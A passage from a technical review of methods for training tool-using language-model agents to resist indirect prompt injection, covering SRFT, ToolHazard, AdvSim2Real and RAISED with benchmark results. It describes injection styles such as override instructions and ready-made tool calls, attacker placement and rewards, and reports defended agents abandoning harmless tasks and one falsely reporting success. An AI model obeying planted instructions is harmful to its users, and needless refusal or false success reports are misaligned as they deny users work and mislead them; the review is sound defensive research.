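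This is the best evidence for SRFT, though it covers one base model, one attacker and a single-step benchmark. It also doesn't quite establish Wang and colleagues' preferred explanation, that the model learns from its own failures. The weaker variant left out the whole comparison between good and bad actions. No variant kept the comparison but used bad actions that came from another model or that Claude made up, so any worked contrast between a good action and a bad one might be as effective.

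The paper also doesn't give AgentDojo scores for plain SFT, which could be much better at stopping fixed attacks. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it is. The first stage of its method is SFT on a mix of clean runs, runs in which the agent resisted an injection, and corrected versions of runs in which it didn't. After this stage alone, the AgentDojo ASR of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.4% to 14.4%. Benign utility also fell, from 63.2% to 45.6%, and the share of attacked tasks completed safely barely changed, from 43.2% to 41.9%.

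### Whether the recorded action is still right

The rule a* = a assumes that planting an instruction doesn't change what the agent should do. The user's goal stays the same, but the best action may change, and the recorded action may not have been the best one to begin with.

The example from the article downloader shows how errors in a recording carry over. The user wanted to save an article and then confirm that it was in the list of downloaded files. The list did not include the article's file name, but the recorded reply told the user that the file appeared to be safely stored. SRFT keeps this reply as the optimal action, and Claude's reflection gives reasons for it. Xu and colleagues used language models to filter TOUCAN for quality, but this recording evidently passed the filter.

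A closing reply also won't mention a planted injection, because the recorded agent never saw it. In the hotel run, a8 would report the booking but not the attempt to get the inbox forwarded, which the user would probably want to know about.

Google DeepMind avoided both problems by generating new targets. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), its researchers planted attacks in synthetic conversations with tool calls and kept the attacks that worked. They then had the model respond again with a warning about such attacks in its prompt. A classifier removed any response that followed the planted instruction or failed to do what the user had asked. The remaining targets fit the attacked context and stay close to the model's own way of writing, which the researchers wanted in order to protect its general quality. In one example, the trained Gemini 2.5 warns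 the user about the attack.

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) also checks its targets, on a larger scale. It plants risks in synthesized harmless runs, including in tool descriptions, user requests and tool results, and keeps a safe version only if it passes a check by a diagnostic model. This left 28,705 runs. But the check requires the user's task to be preserved only "when possible", so a run in which the agent abandons the task can still pass.

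Inserting an injection into a recorded run also models an attacker who adds text but leaves the surrounding data unchanged. Booking hotel A is right because quote B gives a higher price. But an attacker who could add a sentence to quote B might also have changed the price, so a careful agent might check it before paying.

Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can write only where an outsider could plausibly reach, but their program places injections at random and may choose any tool result. In the downloader example, the injection landed in a listing of the user's own files. In the hotel run, it could land in s7, the receipt for the message to Dana, or in s4, beside the hotel's genuine notice about the code. Li and colleagues, who built AgentDyn, note that an instruction in an official part of a page generally deserves more trust than one in a user review, but random placement removes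 this clue from the training data.

The model then has to judge an instruction by whether it serves the user's task. To learn this, it needs examples of helpful instructions, which recorded runs contain only by chance unless someone selects for them. Dhouib and colleagues found that agents defended by SFT sometimes stopped partway through harmless tasks, apparently for lack of such examples. In one example, typical of such defenses, the agent could have retrieved a verification code with its tools but asked the user for it, despite instructions to finish the job alone. In the hotel example, the agent would stop at a5.

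On AgentDyn, where every task needs at least one helpful instruction from a tool, SRFT cut the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B from 9.82% to 1.96%. Benign utility fell from seven of 60 tasks to six. This doesn't show much overcaution, but the model completed so few tasks before training that a large drop wasn't possible. Wang and colleagues give no utility under attack for this benchmark, and argue that a system could end an attacked run and report it to the user. Ending the run would give up the ability to continue the task despite an injection, which the recorded actions were meant to teach.

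### Whether 38 injected tasks are enough

A model trained on the same few attacks may learn to recognize little else. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found this in models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. When they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, Llama-3 with StruQ refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90%, apparently because injections came last in its training data. The undefended model refused them 0.5% and 4% of the time. Inserting one word common in attacks, such as "override", could also raise false refusals by up to 50%.

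SRFT's random positions should prevent the first of these habits, and the 285 ordinary requests and 750 opening phrases add variety. But every planted instruction starts with one of those phrases, so a model could do well in training by looking for them. Plain SFT's failure against RL-Hammer fits this explanation, since that attacker can use different wording. The success of the full method suggests that reflections can steer a model away from relying on the phrases, even when doing so would work in training.

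The low ASR on AgentDojo also counts against the worry. The five training servers include nothing like AgentDojo's bank or Slack workspace, so what the models learned from 38 injected tasks carried over to other tools. It is less clear how well such transfer holds up against attacks optimized for the trained model. Google DeepMind trained Gemini on attacks that misused an email tool and left a calendar tool out of the training. On five tools absent from training, the success rate of old attacks fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers optimized new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the strongest method succeeded 53.6% of the time through the email tool and 94.6% through the calendar, compared with 99.8% and 100% on Gemini 2.0.

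Each of the 38 tasks also asks for just one tool call, and none makes the harmful step part of a longer task that begins with reasonable-looking work. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks in that way, keeping the attacker's goal, the target tool and the position of the text. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 6.2% to 20.8%, which supports the earlier suspicion that single-turn training is weak against delayed attacks. Recorded runs are well suited to training against these attacks, because the planted text stays in context and every later action is a training target, but someone would first have to write the delayed instructions.

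### Histories without mistakes

In an injected recording, the expert took every past action. If the hotel agent mistakenly forwards the inbox at a4, it has to choose a5 in a situation it never saw in training.

This is an old problem with learning by imitation. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that, in the worst case, the error can grow with the square of the run's length. Suppose the agent has a chance ε of slipping at each of T actions while it is on familiar ground. If it recovers at once from every slip, it makes about εT wrong actions on average. If one slip spoils everything after it, the bound is

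ε(T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε at 1%, that is 0.36 wrong actions instead of 0.08 over eight steps, and 1.2 instead of 0.15 over fifteen. The higher figures are upper limits, because real agents often recover from mistakes.

Whether recovery helps depends on the attack. A payment to a stranger takes only one call, but stealing data usually takes several, so an agent that has started can still stop. In one of the AgentDojo runs that Wang and colleagues print, the untrained Qwen3-8B listed the Slack channels, read the messages in one of them, then posted them to an outside website. It could have stopped after either of the first two steps, before any harm was done. SRFT's data contains no history like this. The model's bad proposals appear in the reflections, but the next step always continues from the recorded action.

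Other methods do put mistakes in the history. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes Agent-R, which lets the current model act until it first departs from the expert's run. Agent-R keeps the model's steps through that mistake, adds a reflection and the expert's correction, then attaches the rest of the expert's run. This works if the mistake didn't change the environment. After a wrong booking, the expert's remaining steps would no longer fit because they don't include cancelling it.

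DAgger, an older imitation method, trains the learner on situations that its own actions help produce. The teacher and learner take turns choosing actions, and the learner trains on what the teacher would have done at each point they reach. The drawback here is that DAgger needs an available teacher and live tools.

### A recording cannot react

A recording contains only the results of actions that the expert took. When Qwen proposes to forward the inbox, the call is never executed, so nobody learns whether it would have gone through. The "possible consequences" in SRFT's reflections are therefore Claude's guesses. SRFT adapts a method from *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), in which the agent executes its alternative actions and the reflections draw on the resulting states. That work concerns ordinary tasks such as online shopping, with no planted instructions.

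Guessing the outcome may be good enough for an unauthorized payment, whose effect is obvious. It is less reliable when the outcome depends on the state of the system, such as whether a file exists or an account has the necessary permission. Claude wrote all 38 injected tasks to match the available tools, but a call that fits a tool's description could still fail for the same reason, and there is no way to test it in a recording.

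Reinforcement learning isn't possible for the same reason, since it requires scoring whatever the agent chooses to do. Wang and colleagues see its appeal but consider environments for long agent tasks too costly to build and train in.

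## Generating environments where injections can be run and checked

An executable environment is a program that computes a result for any action the agent takes, not only those an expert once took. It stores emails, bookings and accounts as data, and each tool is code that reads or changes that data. AgentDojo's four environments work this way, but people wrote them by hand. In newer projects, language models write the environments, plant the injections and write the programs that check each run.

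### What an environment adds to a recording

If the hotel agent books hotel B by mistake at a4, an environment stores that booking and returns hotel B's notice as s4. The agent can then look up the booking, cancel it and start again, so training can include mistakes and recoveries.

Wang and colleagues insert injections into a finished tool result, whereas in an environment the developer plants them in a stored record, such as the email with quote B. The agent reads the injection whenever a tool returns that record. If the agent copies the quote into a note and opens the note later, it reads the injection again. If it never opens the email, no attack takes place.

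The third addition is a check on the outcome. For every training example, *Davinci-Tool* keeps a starting state that the program can restore, the sequence of actions and results, the outcome, and the result of an executable check. Restoring the state lets an agent attempt the same task several times from the same point, which reinforcement learning (RL) requires.

An environment with injections has two tasks to check, the user's and the attacker's. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a yes-or-no function for each. Both functions return "no" if the agent halts.

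A language model can also simulate the tools by generating their replies. This makes it easy to cover new subjects, but the same call may return different answers on different runs. Mou and colleagues built ToolHazard, which generates environments as code, partly to avoid this randomness.

### From a seed task to a working program

ToolHazard starts with tasks from ToolACE and API-Bank, two collections of tool-use examples. A language model reads one task and infers what kind of system it would take place in, such as an online shop or a hospital's records. It then writes a blueprint listing the things the system tracks, the rules that govern them, and the operations an agent could perform.

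Next, the model turns the blueprint into Python code. The system becomes a class, its records become stored variables, and each tool becomes a function that enforces the rules. One published example is an electronic health record system with patients, medical records and care providers. Its function for listing records returns an error unless the person logged in is a patient with an active account.

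Two more language-model agents inspect the code. A testing agent calls each tool up to ten times with valid and invalid inputs. A checking agent uses the tool's source code and the state before and after each call to judge whether the tool behaved correctly. ToolHazard discards any environment whose share of correct calls falls below a threshold. This inspection accounts for $0.46 of the average $0.59 in model fees per environment.

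A language model then fills the environment with fictional data and writes a task that fits it. Tasks written without looking at the data often fail. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) points out that they can refer to things that don't exist on the server, so the agent's tool calls don't work. That project samples the live state of its 20 servers before writing a request, and ToolHazard similarly puts the full starting data in the prompt.

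Mou and colleagues describe the resulting tasks as long, averaging 14.85 steps in the training set. But their printed prompt for task generation requires one or a few reads followed by a single change to the data, and rules out tasks with many parts. If they used this prompt, much of the length may come from searches and lookups. The hotel run, however, makes three changes rather than one (a booking, a confirmation and a message).

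### Finding a place for the injection

ToolHazard searches for places to put injections, while most earlier benchmarks used places that a person had picked. An attribute, such as the body of an email, qualifies if it holds free text, at least one tool can write to it, and at least one tool returns it to the agent. The first condition excludes dates, ID numbers and fields with a fixed set of values. To check the other two, a language model reads the code of every tool and lists the attributes that each tool reads and writes.

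An attribute that passes could still be irrelevant to a given task. ToolHazard therefore runs an agent on the clean task and keeps only the records the agent opened. Among these, it prefers records opened early and, within a single tool result, text that appears late.

A language model then writes the injected task. The task must change the environment, must not already be fulfilled, and must be unrelated to the user's request. An attack agent uses the environment's tools to append the text to the chosen record.

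The text presents the injected task in six styles. It can tell the model to drop its earlier instructions, pose as an urgent message from the user, or imitate a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed. It can also present the task as a rule attached to the record, claim that the run will count as a failure unless the model does the task, or supply a ready-made tool call.

The search shows that some tool can write to a field, but not that an outsider could. Mou and colleagues assume that the attacker has the same tools as the agent. One of their examples puts the injection in a patient's medical history, which a stranger normally couldn't access. In the hotel run, the same assumption would allow an injection in the user's own notes. Training on such cases could make an agent suspicious of records it has good reason to trust, which is also a drawback of random placement in edited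 recordings.

### Programs that check the final state

For each task, a language model lists conditions that should hold at the end and writes a short function to test each one. The score is the share of conditions that hold:

Score = (1/K) Σ fk(S_final)

Here K is the number of conditions, S_final is the state of the environment after the run, and f_k is 1 if condition k holds and 0 otherwise. For the hotel task, one function might check for a confirmed booking at hotel A and another for a message sending Dana the confirmation. An agent that books the room but doesn't message Dana scores 0.5. A separate function would check for a message to the attacker's address.

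The functions check only the final state, so they accept any route to the right result. They also miss anything that leaves no trace in that state, such as a false statement in the closing reply or a harmful change that the agent later reversed. ToolHazard mostly avoids this problem by requiring injected tasks to change the data, so its training never covers attacks aimed only at what the agent tells the user.

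Partial scores could also give credit to an agent that does nothing, because some conditions, such as "no booking exists at hotel B", may already hold at the start. The rule that an injected task must not already be fulfilled does not prevent this, because it applies to the task as a whole and not to each condition.

Three master's students reviewed the test environments and 92 candidate tasks. They judged more than 99% of the tasks solvable, and their verdicts on one run per task matched the generated functions' results more than 95% of the time. Mou and colleagues kept 87 tasks after removing faulty or ambiguous cases. This is good evidence for the benchmark, but the students did not review the training environments. Errors matter more there because RL reinforces whatever behavior the functions reward, including behavior that exploits their mistakes.

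In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), which generates command-line tasks, a language model writes a reference solution along with each task, and the environment enters the training pool only if that solution passes the generated tests. This catches broken environments and tests that are too strict. It can't catch tests that pass no matter what the agent does, but running the tests on the untouched starting state would expose many of those.

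### From 191 environments to 1,040 samples

In ToolHazard, 191 environments passed quality inspection, and Mou and colleagues split them into 140 candidates for training and 51 for testing. They then excluded more than half because those environments had no suitable place to put an injection where an agent would reach it during a task.

| Stage | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Environments that passed inspection | 140 | 51 |
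| With a reachable place for an injection | 60 | 28 |
| User tasks | 300 | 87 |
| Task and attack combinations | 1,800 | |
| Kept after filtering | 1,040 | |
| Used for SFT / for RL | 711 / 329 | |

The 300 training tasks come from five starting states per environment, and applying six styles of attack to each task gives the 1,800 combinations. Filtering removed invalid constructions and injections that the agent never saw. At the reported average prices, the training side cost about $190 in model fees, not counting environments that failed inspection, so cost is unlikely to limit the size of such datasets.

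ToolHazard's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage uses successful runs from the clean versions of the environments, so the model learns to use tools and format its calls without seeing any injections. Injections appear only in the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, where the agent makes eight attempts at each attacked task and the reward is its score on the user's task minus its score on the injected one. The model therefore has to learn from its own attempts to continue the user's task after an injection, because training never includes a written example of this.

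### What clean training did by itself

Mou and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on the 28 held-out environments and on AgentDojo. "Completion" in the table is the score they define for the user's task in attacked runs.

| Model and training | ToolHazard completion | ToolHazard ASR | AgentDojo completion | AgentDojo ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 38.19% | 25.05% | 30.03% | 14.23% |
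| + SFT | 67.29% | 29.88% | 37.93% | 14.65% |
| + SFT and RL | 68.87% | 32.41% | 40.14% | 13.07% |
| + full ToolHazard training | 70.68% | 22.76% | 41.73% | 7.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 67.64% | 36.10% | 43.05% | 29.16% |
| + SFT | 74.20% | 22.53% | 45.83% | 27.78% |
| + SFT and RL | 73.93% | 19.27% | 46.53% | 27.08% |
| + full ToolHazard training | 75.94% | 18.06% | 52.08% | 18.34% |

The paper's main text doesn't explain how "SFT and RL" differs from the full training, which also consists of SFT and RL. An appendix labels a row for the 8B model "SFT+RL (Clean Env.)", so the models in the "SFT and RL" rows above were almost certainly trained without injections too. If so, comparing them with the fully trained models isolates the effect of the injections. Wang and colleagues' experiments on edited recordings had no such control.

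For the 4B model, clean SFT raised completion from 38% to 67%, but it also raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 25% to 30%. Clean RL raised both a little more. A model that makes mistakes in its tool calls is bad at following both the user's instructions and an attacker's, so training it to use tools removes some accidental protection. Adding injections to the training lowered ASR by almost 10 points from its clean-trained peak, to only about two points below the untrained model's.

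The 8B model behaved differently. Its ASR on ToolHazard's own benchmark fell by 18 points, but clean training accounts for nearly 17 of them, so comparing only the first and last rows would greatly overstate the effect of the injections. Perhaps the model already used tools well enough to carry out attacks, and clean training mainly taught it to stick to the task.

The AgentDojo results are stronger evidence for training with injections. Training on clean trajectories barely changed the attack success rate (ASR) there, while the full training, which included injections, lowered it by about seven percentage points for the 4B model and eleven for the 8B model. None of the training data came from AgentDojo's environments. Still, an ASR of 18% means that nearly one in five attacks succeeds, and these attacks are fixed rather than adapted to the trained model.

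*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, by Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026), gives another reason to test clean agent data separately. They fine-tuned five models on harmless web or coding tasks, and all five then carried out more harmful user requests than before. Llama-3.1-8B's success on ordinary web tasks rose from 2% to 22%, while the share of harmful web tasks it carried out rose from 33% to 64%. This shows that training a model to use tools can weaken its existing safety training, but it doesn't show how the same models would handle injections, because the harmful requests came directly from the user.

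Mou and colleagues also trained the 8B model on three of the six attack styles and tested it on the other three, to see whether the protection extends to unfamiliar styles. ASR was 37.2% without training, 28.8% after clean training, 26.9% after training on three styles and 25.5% after training on all six. Most of the improvement again came from clean training. The 37.2% figure is puzzling, because the untrained model averages about 52% on the same three styles in the paper's main results.

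The style of attack mattered a great deal for larger models, none of which had this training. GPT-5 carried out 1% of the injected tasks when the injected text contained only an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, and 59% when it contained a ready-made tool call, so testing only the first style would have greatly understated its vulnerability.

### When the agent reads the injection

Earlier injections succeed more often in some experiments, but much of the difference may come from whether the agent reads them at all. Mou and colleagues found a higher ASR when they planted the text in the first suitable record that an agent would open than when they used the second or a random one. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, ran GPT-4o-mini on 20 short tasks and moved the injection from the first planned tool to the fifth. ASR fell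 from 60% to 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%. But every task needed at most three tools, and the agent often finished sooner, so it never reached the injection in 13 of the 20 runs at the second position. Among runs that did reach it, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. That may still be a decline, but it rests on very few runs. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, counted only injections that the agent had read. Across 1,440 tests with records in every possible order, ASR changed little with reading order, though attacks on those tasks rarely succeeded, so the tests could have missed a modest effect. They also found shorter tasks easier to attack, which counts against the idea that an injection is much more likely to succeed when the agent has more steps left.

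The injection's position seems to matter more. Guo and colleagues put identical instructions in different files of a coding project. GPT-5.4 followed them 2.6 times as often in documentation and to-do files as in code or data files. In their tool-use tasks, GPT-4o's ASR was 51% for text at the end of a record and 40% for text at the start. Models differed in which sources' instructions they tended to follow, so a developer can't assume that two models have the same vulnerabilities.

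ToolHazard's search favors records that the agent opens early and text near the end of a result, and it always appends the injection to the existing content. These choices produce strong attacks, but they could also teach models a shortcut. Models trained on single-turn examples with injections only at the end learned to ignore whatever came last, and ToolHazard's training data could have a similar effect. Placing some injections where they are less likely to succeed would reduce this risk.

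### Simulated web pages

ToolHazard doesn't cover agents that use a web browser. Building working websites for them is harder than writing a few Python functions, and a site generated by a language model can look right without working. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) therefore repeatedly checks and repairs generated sites before any agent trains on them.

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan et al., 2026) uses a world model, a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action, instead of building websites. The world model, WebWorld-14B, was trained on real web pages. It takes the history of a browsing session and the agent's latest click or entry, then generates the next page as a text outline of its contents and controls. An attacker plants an injection by asking WebWorld to include a particular notice in the page. WebWorld tends to soften or drop implausible requests,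 which keeps attacks close to what the author of a real page could post.

The trained agent is Qwen3.5-4B. It fills in web forms, for instance by applying a shop's rules to a customer's record, and has up to 12 actions to finish each task. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the run and judges whether the agent completed the task. The world model and the judge stay fixed throughout training.

Training has two stages of three rounds each. In the first, there are no injections. A second copy of the 4B model, called the curriculum, learns to write tasks of suitable difficulty. The agent attempts each proposed task several times, and the curriculum's reward depends on the share p of attempts that succeed:

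q(p) = 1 − 2|p − ½|

When the agent attempts a task six times, the task scores 1 if the agent completes it three times, 1/3 if it completes it once or five times, and 0 if it always or never completes it. A penalty discourages near-duplicates. Because training compares the agent's attempts at a task, the agent learns nothing when they all get the same reward. In the first recorded update, this happened on 178 of 300 tasks.

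In the second stage, the curriculum stops changing and a third copy of the model learns to attack. Simply rewarding it whenever the agent fails would also give it credit for failures that had nothing to do with the attack. Hashmi and colleagues instead reward a "success flip". They save several clean runs of a task, replay each one up to a chosen step, insert the injection and let the agent continue. Leaving out a penalty for repetition, the attacker's reward is

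R = Σ ci bi vi / Σ ci

where ci is 1 if clean run i succeeded, bi is 1 if the attacked version failed, and vi is 1 if the requested notice appeared on the page. Suppose four of six clean runs succeeded, and three of those four fail after a visible injection. The reward is 3/4. The two runs that had already failed count for nothing.

The agent then trains on a mix of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and clean tasks. It gets +1 for completing the task and −1 for failing. If the attacker named a target action, a failure that avoids that action gets 0 instead, so halting scores better than obeying the attacker.

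### Results in simulation and in a browser

Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent on 150 form-filling tasks with no attack, against the three attackers saved during training, and against Kimi-K3, a much larger model that was not used in training. They also ran some versions of the agent in a real Chromium browser, where a program checked the submitted form. All figures in the table are completion rates.

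| Agent | Simulation, clean | Trained attackers | Kimi-K3 attacks | Browser, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% | 25.56% |
| After stage 1 (no injections) | 79.33% | 54.34% | not tested | 44.44% |
| After both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% | not tested |
| Stage 2 only | 76.67% | 57.04% | not tested | not tested |

Training improved task completion with and without attacks, so the agent didn't gain robustness by giving up on tasks. The gain against Kimi-K3 is also encouraging, since the agent had never faced that attacker, but Kimi-K3 still caused most tasks to fail with just one injection per run.

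As with ToolHazard's 8B model, much of the improvement came before the agent saw any injections. Stage 1 alone accounts for 6.3 of the 9.4 points gained against the trained attackers. Stage 2 alone, starting from the untrained model, gained 9.0 points, so the two stages seem to provide much of the same benefit. It is unclear how much of the 7.7-point gain against Kimi-K3 came from training with injections, because the stage 1 agent wasn't tested against Kimi-K3. The repeated tests also used a single trained agent, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

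The first stage of training carried over to browser pages that no world model had written, where completion rose from 25.56% to 44.44%. Much of this gain came from the agent submitting the form more often. The share of runs in which it never did so fell from 16.2% to 2.0%. The agent also filled in 73% of fields correctly, up from 53%.

But the browser tests included no attacks and left out every agent from stage 2, so there is no evidence yet from a real browser that training against simulated injections makes an agent more robust. The study also measures only whether the agent completed the task, so its scores can't be converted into an attack success rate (ASR). An agent that completes the form and also does what the attacker wanted may count as a success if the judge overlooks the extra action, and an agent that safely stops counts as a failure.

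### Relying on a model as the judge

The agent from the end of stage 1 completed far more of the clean tasks in simulation (79%, according to the judge) than in the browser (44%). When the task was to find the cheapest item that met every requirement, the judge accepted between 40% and 58% of runs in simulation, depending on the version of the agent, but none passed the browser's check.

Several things contribute to the gap. The browser rejects badly formed actions that the world model accepts. The world model can also display a value that the agent never entered, which makes a wrong form look right. The judge also accepted wrong answers, such as totals of 10,102 and 8,862 where the correct answer was 21,042. Even on runs recorded in the browser, where the pages were real, it accepted between 7.5% and 10.4% of the runs that failed the program's check, though it never rejected one that passed.

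An error rate of that size doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison between agents if it stays about the same. The judge ranked the four agents tested in the browser in the same order as the program did. But attacks may change the judge's errors, because it reads the same pages as the agent, including the injections. AgentDojo avoids this danger by using programs as judges. Hashmi and colleagues have no program to check the judge against in the attacked runs.

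The success-flip reward can also credit the attacker for an injection that makes the task impossible. For example, an injection might lead the world model to produce a page without a button the agent needs, so the agent would fail however well it resisted the attacker. Hashmi and colleagues don't check whether the task is still possible after an injection. In 13.4% of the test cases where a success turned into a failure, the agent had taken exactly the same actions as in the clean run, apart from its closing message. In one type of case, the simulated site responded to the final click with a notice that it had blocked the submission. The agent honestly reported this to the user, which the training would penalize.

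What the agent saw is also uncertain. The exact wording the trained attackers requested appeared on the page in fewer than 0.5% of test runs, compared with 72% to 81% for Kimi-K3. Completion was much lower in runs where the trained attackers requested an injection, so their requests probably changed the pages in some other way. A working website would store the planted text and return it unchanged.

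### Realism and coverage

ToolHazard's environments are similar in size to AgentDojo's hand-written ones, averaging 18.25 stored attributes and 18.28 tools, compared with 17.35 and 18.5. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that generated code may lack the peculiarities and rare failures of real company systems. The data are also tidier than a real inbox, because a language model filled each environment with a handful of plausible records. An agent that does well in these environments might do worse among thousands of messages, where legitimate emails often contain odd requests too.

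The seed tasks limit the range of subjects the environments cover. Well over half of the 28 test environments concern health or fitness, from hospital billing to sleep tracking. The 60 training environments are more varied and include a bank, a hotel booking system and a chat application, but their subjects come from the same two collections. Mou and colleagues describe the training and test environments as separate, though a review system for online shops appears in both lists. Adding new seed tasks would widen the range with little human work, which is the main advantage of generating environments.

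A compromised environment can also contaminate the training runs a model produces in it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) showed that an agent trained on such runs can learn hidden malicious behavior.

A narrower limitation is that an injected task must be unrelated to the user's request. This rule keeps the two checks separate, because no action can count toward both tasks. But it also excludes attacks that alter the user's task, such as a line in quote B claiming that hotel A has closed and that the agent should book hotel B. An agent could do well in ToolHazard's training by ignoring anything off topic, but this would not protect it from a lie about the hotel.

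## Using the clean run as the teacher

An agent's behavior on clean text can serve as the training target for the same text with an injection added, so developers need neither expert demonstrations nor a reward. For example, if the agent books hotel A when quote B is harmless, it should still book hotel A when quote B also contains an instruction to forward the inbox. RAISED and SecOPD, two methods from 2026, both work this way. The original model acts as the teacher and receives the clean text, while a copy, the student, receives the injected text and learns to match the teacher's predictions.

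### The aim

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes an earlier version for single prompts. A model answers a plain prompt, the developer wraps the prompt in a jailbreak or a cue that invites flattery, and training teaches the model to give its original answer anyway. Dhouib and colleagues extend this to agents in RAISED, and state the aim as

B_θ(c̃) ≡ B_θ0(c)

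c is the agent's context partway through a clean run, and c̃ is the same context with injections planted in the tool results. The original model is θ0, the trained one is θ, and B is the distribution over everything the model goes on to do. The sign ≡ means that both sides have the same joint probabilities for whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it completes the attacker's. If training achieved this, utility under attack would equal the original model's benign utility, and the attack success rate (ASR) would fall to the rate at which the original model completes the attacker's task by accident.

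The formula's right-hand side refers to the original model because an agent that always halts would satisfy the formula if the trained model were on both sides.

Meeting this aim also takes more than a low ASR. In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a defense called ARGUS on questions about audio clips with spoken injections. The defended model fully or partly followed only 0.1% of the injections, but they still disrupted its answers. It answered 33.1% of the attacked questions correctly, compared with 60.6% for the undefended model on clean questions.

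The aim also covers the case of the hotel's mailed code, where an agent fails if it ignores every instruction in a tool result. The notice in s4 appears in both the clean and the injected context, so it should keep its normal effect. Only the planted request, which is absent from the clean context, should have no effect.

| What the agent has read | If it ignores all instructions in tool results | If it matches the original model on clean text |
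|---|---|---|
| Planted request in s3 | Books hotel A | Books hotel A |
| Hotel's notice in s4 | Stops, or asks the user for the code | Reads the code |
| Both | Stops, or asks the user for the code | Reads the code |

The blanket rule can keep an agent from doing useful work. On AgentDyn, Li and colleagues tested filters that scan tool results for injections, and two of them cut utility to nearly zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from planted ones.

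### Drift and unfinished tasks

Dhouib and colleagues designed RAISED to avoid two side effects of earlier training. One is that the model's predictions change even on text unrelated to injections. To measure this drift, they trained Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 injected runs separately with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and RAISED's loss. They then fed each trained model the original model's correct answers to 500 quiz and arithmetic questions, token by token, and compared the predictions.

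| Training | KL from original to trained model | KL from trained to original model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.044 | 0.055 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| RAISED's loss | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

In the first column, RAISED's drift is 44 times lower than SFT's and 29 times lower than DPO's. Doubling the training data increased drift for all three, to 0.061 for SFT, 0.037 for DPO and 0.0016 for RAISED. This measure favors RAISED, because RAISED's loss is a KL divergence from the original model. Dhouib and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that drift makes an agent worse at its tasks.

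As a possible source of DPO's drift, they point to the weakness seen earlier with the omelette recipe, and work out when it occurs. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. One small training step changes those log-probabilities by about

Δ log p(preferred) = α(|g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻)

Δ log p(rejected) = α(g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²)

where α is a positive step size. The gap between them always grows, by α|g⁺ − g⁻|². But if g⁺·g⁻ lies between |g⁺|² and |g⁻|², both responses become less likely. With g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), for example, the preferred response loses α and the rejected one loses 3α.

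The other side effect is that agents leave harmless tasks unfinished when a tool result tells them what to do next. Dhouib and colleagues present eleven such tasks, seven for Gemma and four for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. The original models and the RAISED models completed all eleven, models trained with Meta-SecAlign's recipe completed five, and models trained with SFT completed none.

In one task, the agent had to open a course for enrollment, and a tool reported that the syllabus had to be published first. The SFT model asked the user to publish it, the Meta-SecAlign model asked whether it should publish it, and the RAISED model published it and opened the course. Some failures were worse than stopping. When asked to change a password, the SFT model reported success without having read the verification code that the change required.

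Dhouib and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate the problem, so the counts don't measure how common it is. They attribute the problem to defensive training that rarely rewards a model for following instructions in tool results, so the model can do well by never following such instructions.

### How RAISED makes its training runs

To counter that shortcut, RAISED needs clean runs that contain instructions worth following. The model being defended generates these runs itself, doing three jobs in separate calls with no shared memory.

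It first writes a small environment with stored data, three to six tools in Python, a user request and a program that checks for success. Most tasks take three to eight calls that build on one another. The prompt often specifies a task in which a tool result reveals a necessary step, how to recover from a failed call, or that a seemingly finished action needs a follow-up. In 30% of the tasks meant to include a step that only a tool result reveals, the prompt also specifies wording that resembles an injection, so that the student can't learn to judge an instruction by its tone alone.

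The model then attempts the task with the tools running. RAISED keeps only successful runs. If the task involves changing something, the checking program must also fail on the starting data and pass on the final data. This excludes checks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. ToolHazard's partial scores may have this weakness.

The model's last job is to play the attacker. It picks a goal that suits the environment and, if necessary, adds tools for carrying it out. These tools also appear in the clean version, so their presence doesn't reveal the attack. The model writes each injection from the tool result it will alter, the attacker's goal, the list of tools and any injections already planted in that run. It isn't given the user's request or the solution, and a real attacker who sends the same poisoned quote to many customers would have about as little information.

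Dhouib and colleagues collected 10,000 runs in this way for each model they defended. RAISED takes its targets from the clean runs, so it never executes the attacked versions, and some of the injections may be too weak to mislead the model. This does little harm, because if an injection doesn't change the model's prediction, the student already matches the teacher there and the loss is zero. Hong and colleagues show that such positions produce no gradient at the start of training with a loss of this kind.

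### Matching the teacher's predictions

For each token that the model wrote in a clean run, RAISED stores the teacher's probabilities for the next token, q_i. The student then reads the run in either its clean or its injected form, each half the time, and training minimizes

L = Σ D(q_i ‖ p_θ(· | h_i))

where D is the KL divergence, p_θ is the student's prediction, and h_i is the history the student has read, clean or injected. The target is the same in both cases. The clean half keeps the student close to the original model, while the injected half teaches it to predict as if the injection weren't there.

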